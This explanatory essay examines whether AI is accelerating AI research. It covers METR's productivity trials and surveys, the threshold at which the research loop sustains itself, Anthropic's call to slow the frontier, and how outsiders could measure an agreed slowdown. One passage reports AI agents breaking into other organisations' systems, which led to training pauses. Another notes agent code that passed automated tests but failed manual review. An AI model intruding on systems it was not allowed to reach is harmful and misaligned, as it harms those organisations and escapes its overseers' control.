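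Even if people answered accurately, a large speedup on some tasks could produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The work then takes 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 80% of the work by the same factor, the researcher is 3.8 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish can reduce the effect on progress further.

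Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI help if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author considers this very unlikely and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

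The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's assumption is strong, since AI-written programs can easily be longer than necessary.

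METR's best-known experiment showed why it distrusts people's own estimates. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source software they already knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR's progress report (2025) also describes giving some of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

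Those results apply to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on programs they knew unusually well. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI had started to help. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both results were consistent with no effect, though the selection problem described earlier probably made both estimates too low. That problem also makes the trial harder to run as tools improve.

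METR has also collected estimates from outside Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In the full results, METR (2026) gives 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. Knowing the trial results better than most people may have made them more careful, or just more sceptical that AI helps.

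In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey to assess the risks of automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing meant it gave little evidence about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's November report found such an acceleration.

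### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the loop was to sustaining itself. They express the condition as a product of three quantities:

return to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort had each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, it adds 6.5 ECI points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

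They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released then, and by 2026 staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as fast, as in the top row of the earlier table.

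But the fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration. The following table repeats the calculation with smaller ones.

| Gain in research speed over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2x | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.5x | 2.6% | 6 times |
| 1.3x | 1.7% | 9 times |

Naam reaches a similar range in an essay for the economics blog Noahpinion, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, and to surpass people in fields where programs can check the answers, such as mathematics. He doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

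Part of Naam's evidence is that AI still often needs help with real research. OpenAI's models finished only 86% of its researchers' shortest tasks, those under 15 minutes, without intervention. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and failures were independent, the models would complete it unaided 22% of the time. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

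Both estimates are averages over a period in which AI became useful for research quite suddenly. Gaining points adds almost nothing to research while a model can barely program, but later points may add much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising for this reason. The productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with the newest internal model was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were accurate and applied to all of research, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as the two models were fewer than five points apart.

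The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

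Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a later stage, when AI has replaced the researchers. Doubling software efficiency then roughly doubles the research workforce, because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast efficiency has historically grown relative to the research effort behind it. Forethought thinks efficiency has probably grown faster, which would make a self-sustaining acceleration likely at that stage if experiments didn't need more chips. Forethought and Naam therefore disagree partly because they are describing different stages.

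A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computing to 55% of the original, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient makes training just under 2 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a program can quickly check whether a change worked, as when making existing software run faster, and least in designing new kinds of models.

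*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The harvest speeds up at first, then returns to the speed at which people can pick the rest. It need not slow down if the robots keep learning to reach higher branches. METR's twelve-month outlook suggests that Anthropic had not yet run out of advances that agents could help make, but it can't show how many were left.

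### Slowing by choice

While METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace within the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

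OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Trump's administration had encouraged companies to police themselves. Without government backing, a company that slows down has to trust its competitors to do the same, and Chinese developers may ignore any agreement among American ones.

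METR's report can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay, because its data end less than seven weeks later and its main figure averages a whole year. Some people nevertheless saw it as proof that the company hadn't followed its own advice. The report does show that a company returning to the earlier pace would give up about half of its current progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 for security reasons, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Short pauses have little effect on a year's progress. A company that stops all work for two weeks a year and otherwise keeps its usual pace loses about 4% of its progress. One that works at half its usual pace for a whole year falls six months behind. The lasting delay may be shorter in either case, because manufacturers keep making chips and researchers can keep thinking in the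 meantime, so the company has more computing power and more untested ideas when it returns to full speed.

Public opposition can also slow AI, even if the companies don't choose to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about a ninth of what the largest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone. This is a small obstacle so far, but it could grow.

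### Measuring an agreed slowdown

Any agreement to slow down needs a measure of pace that outsiders can check. They can check training compute because large runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. But Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so limiting that growth wouldn't have prevented the acceleration. Release dates are also unreliable, because a company can postpone its releases while it uses each new model to build the next.

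Capability scores for unreleased models would more closely measure what an agreement is meant to limit. But a company can raise its score by training for the tests, or appear slower by leaving out its best model. Evaluators would therefore need access to internal models and the freedom to choose new tests. METR had much of this access for eleven weeks, and its staff still disagreed about the size of the acceleration.

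Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic publishes a chart of Claude's role in its research, and Naam notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Benjamin Todd extended the trend and expected Claude to lead most internal research by mid-2027 and approach full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first. The chart also measures who does the work, which can change a lot without an equal change in the speed of research.

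Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data that would show the strength of the loop more directly: the training compute of recent models, the split of research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Experiments on research teams, like the one described earlier, are expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone helps little but doubling both helps a lot, a shortage of chips would soon limit what AI researchers could add.

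Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, for the reasons McCandlish gave. One possible compromise is for embedded evaluators to see the data and publish only their conclusions. But readers of METR's report already have only conclusions, so they can't judge for themselves whether 2 is a better estimate than 1.3.

### What a forecast assumes about slowing

Forecasters could ignore the possibility of a serious slowdown without much harm as long as it seemed improbable. By late 2026 they had to say whether they were predicting what was technically possible or what would happen. In August, the AI Futures Project chose to predict what was technically possible.

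The choice can change the numbers a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If they think a slowdown is 30% likely, their overall probability is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

A second forecaster might publish the same 38%, but as the chance without a slowdown, which would make them much more sceptical about the technology. Similarly, a forecaster who moves from 50% to 38% may have seen disappointing results, or may only have begun to take a slowdown seriously.

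A deliberate slowdown would also make forecasts harder to score. If governments stop large training runs in 2027 and a predicted milestone isn't reached, a forecast that assumed no slowdown was neither right nor wrong. A forecaster who expected too much progress could then use any pause as an excuse. To prevent this, forecasters have to define a slowdown in advance, for example as a law or agreement that stops the leading companies from training larger models for at least six months.

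The methods for judging how long a trend will last also differ in which causes of its ending they cover. Gott's formula covers all of them, including a political decision. An extrapolation of compute or time horizons covers only causes that have already affected the data, so it leaves out government limits on the pace of AI progress, because no government had yet imposed any.

Forecasts can make a slowdown more likely. Officials who believe that AI could take over AI research in 2027 have more reason to intervene before it does, and their intervention may make the forecast wrong.
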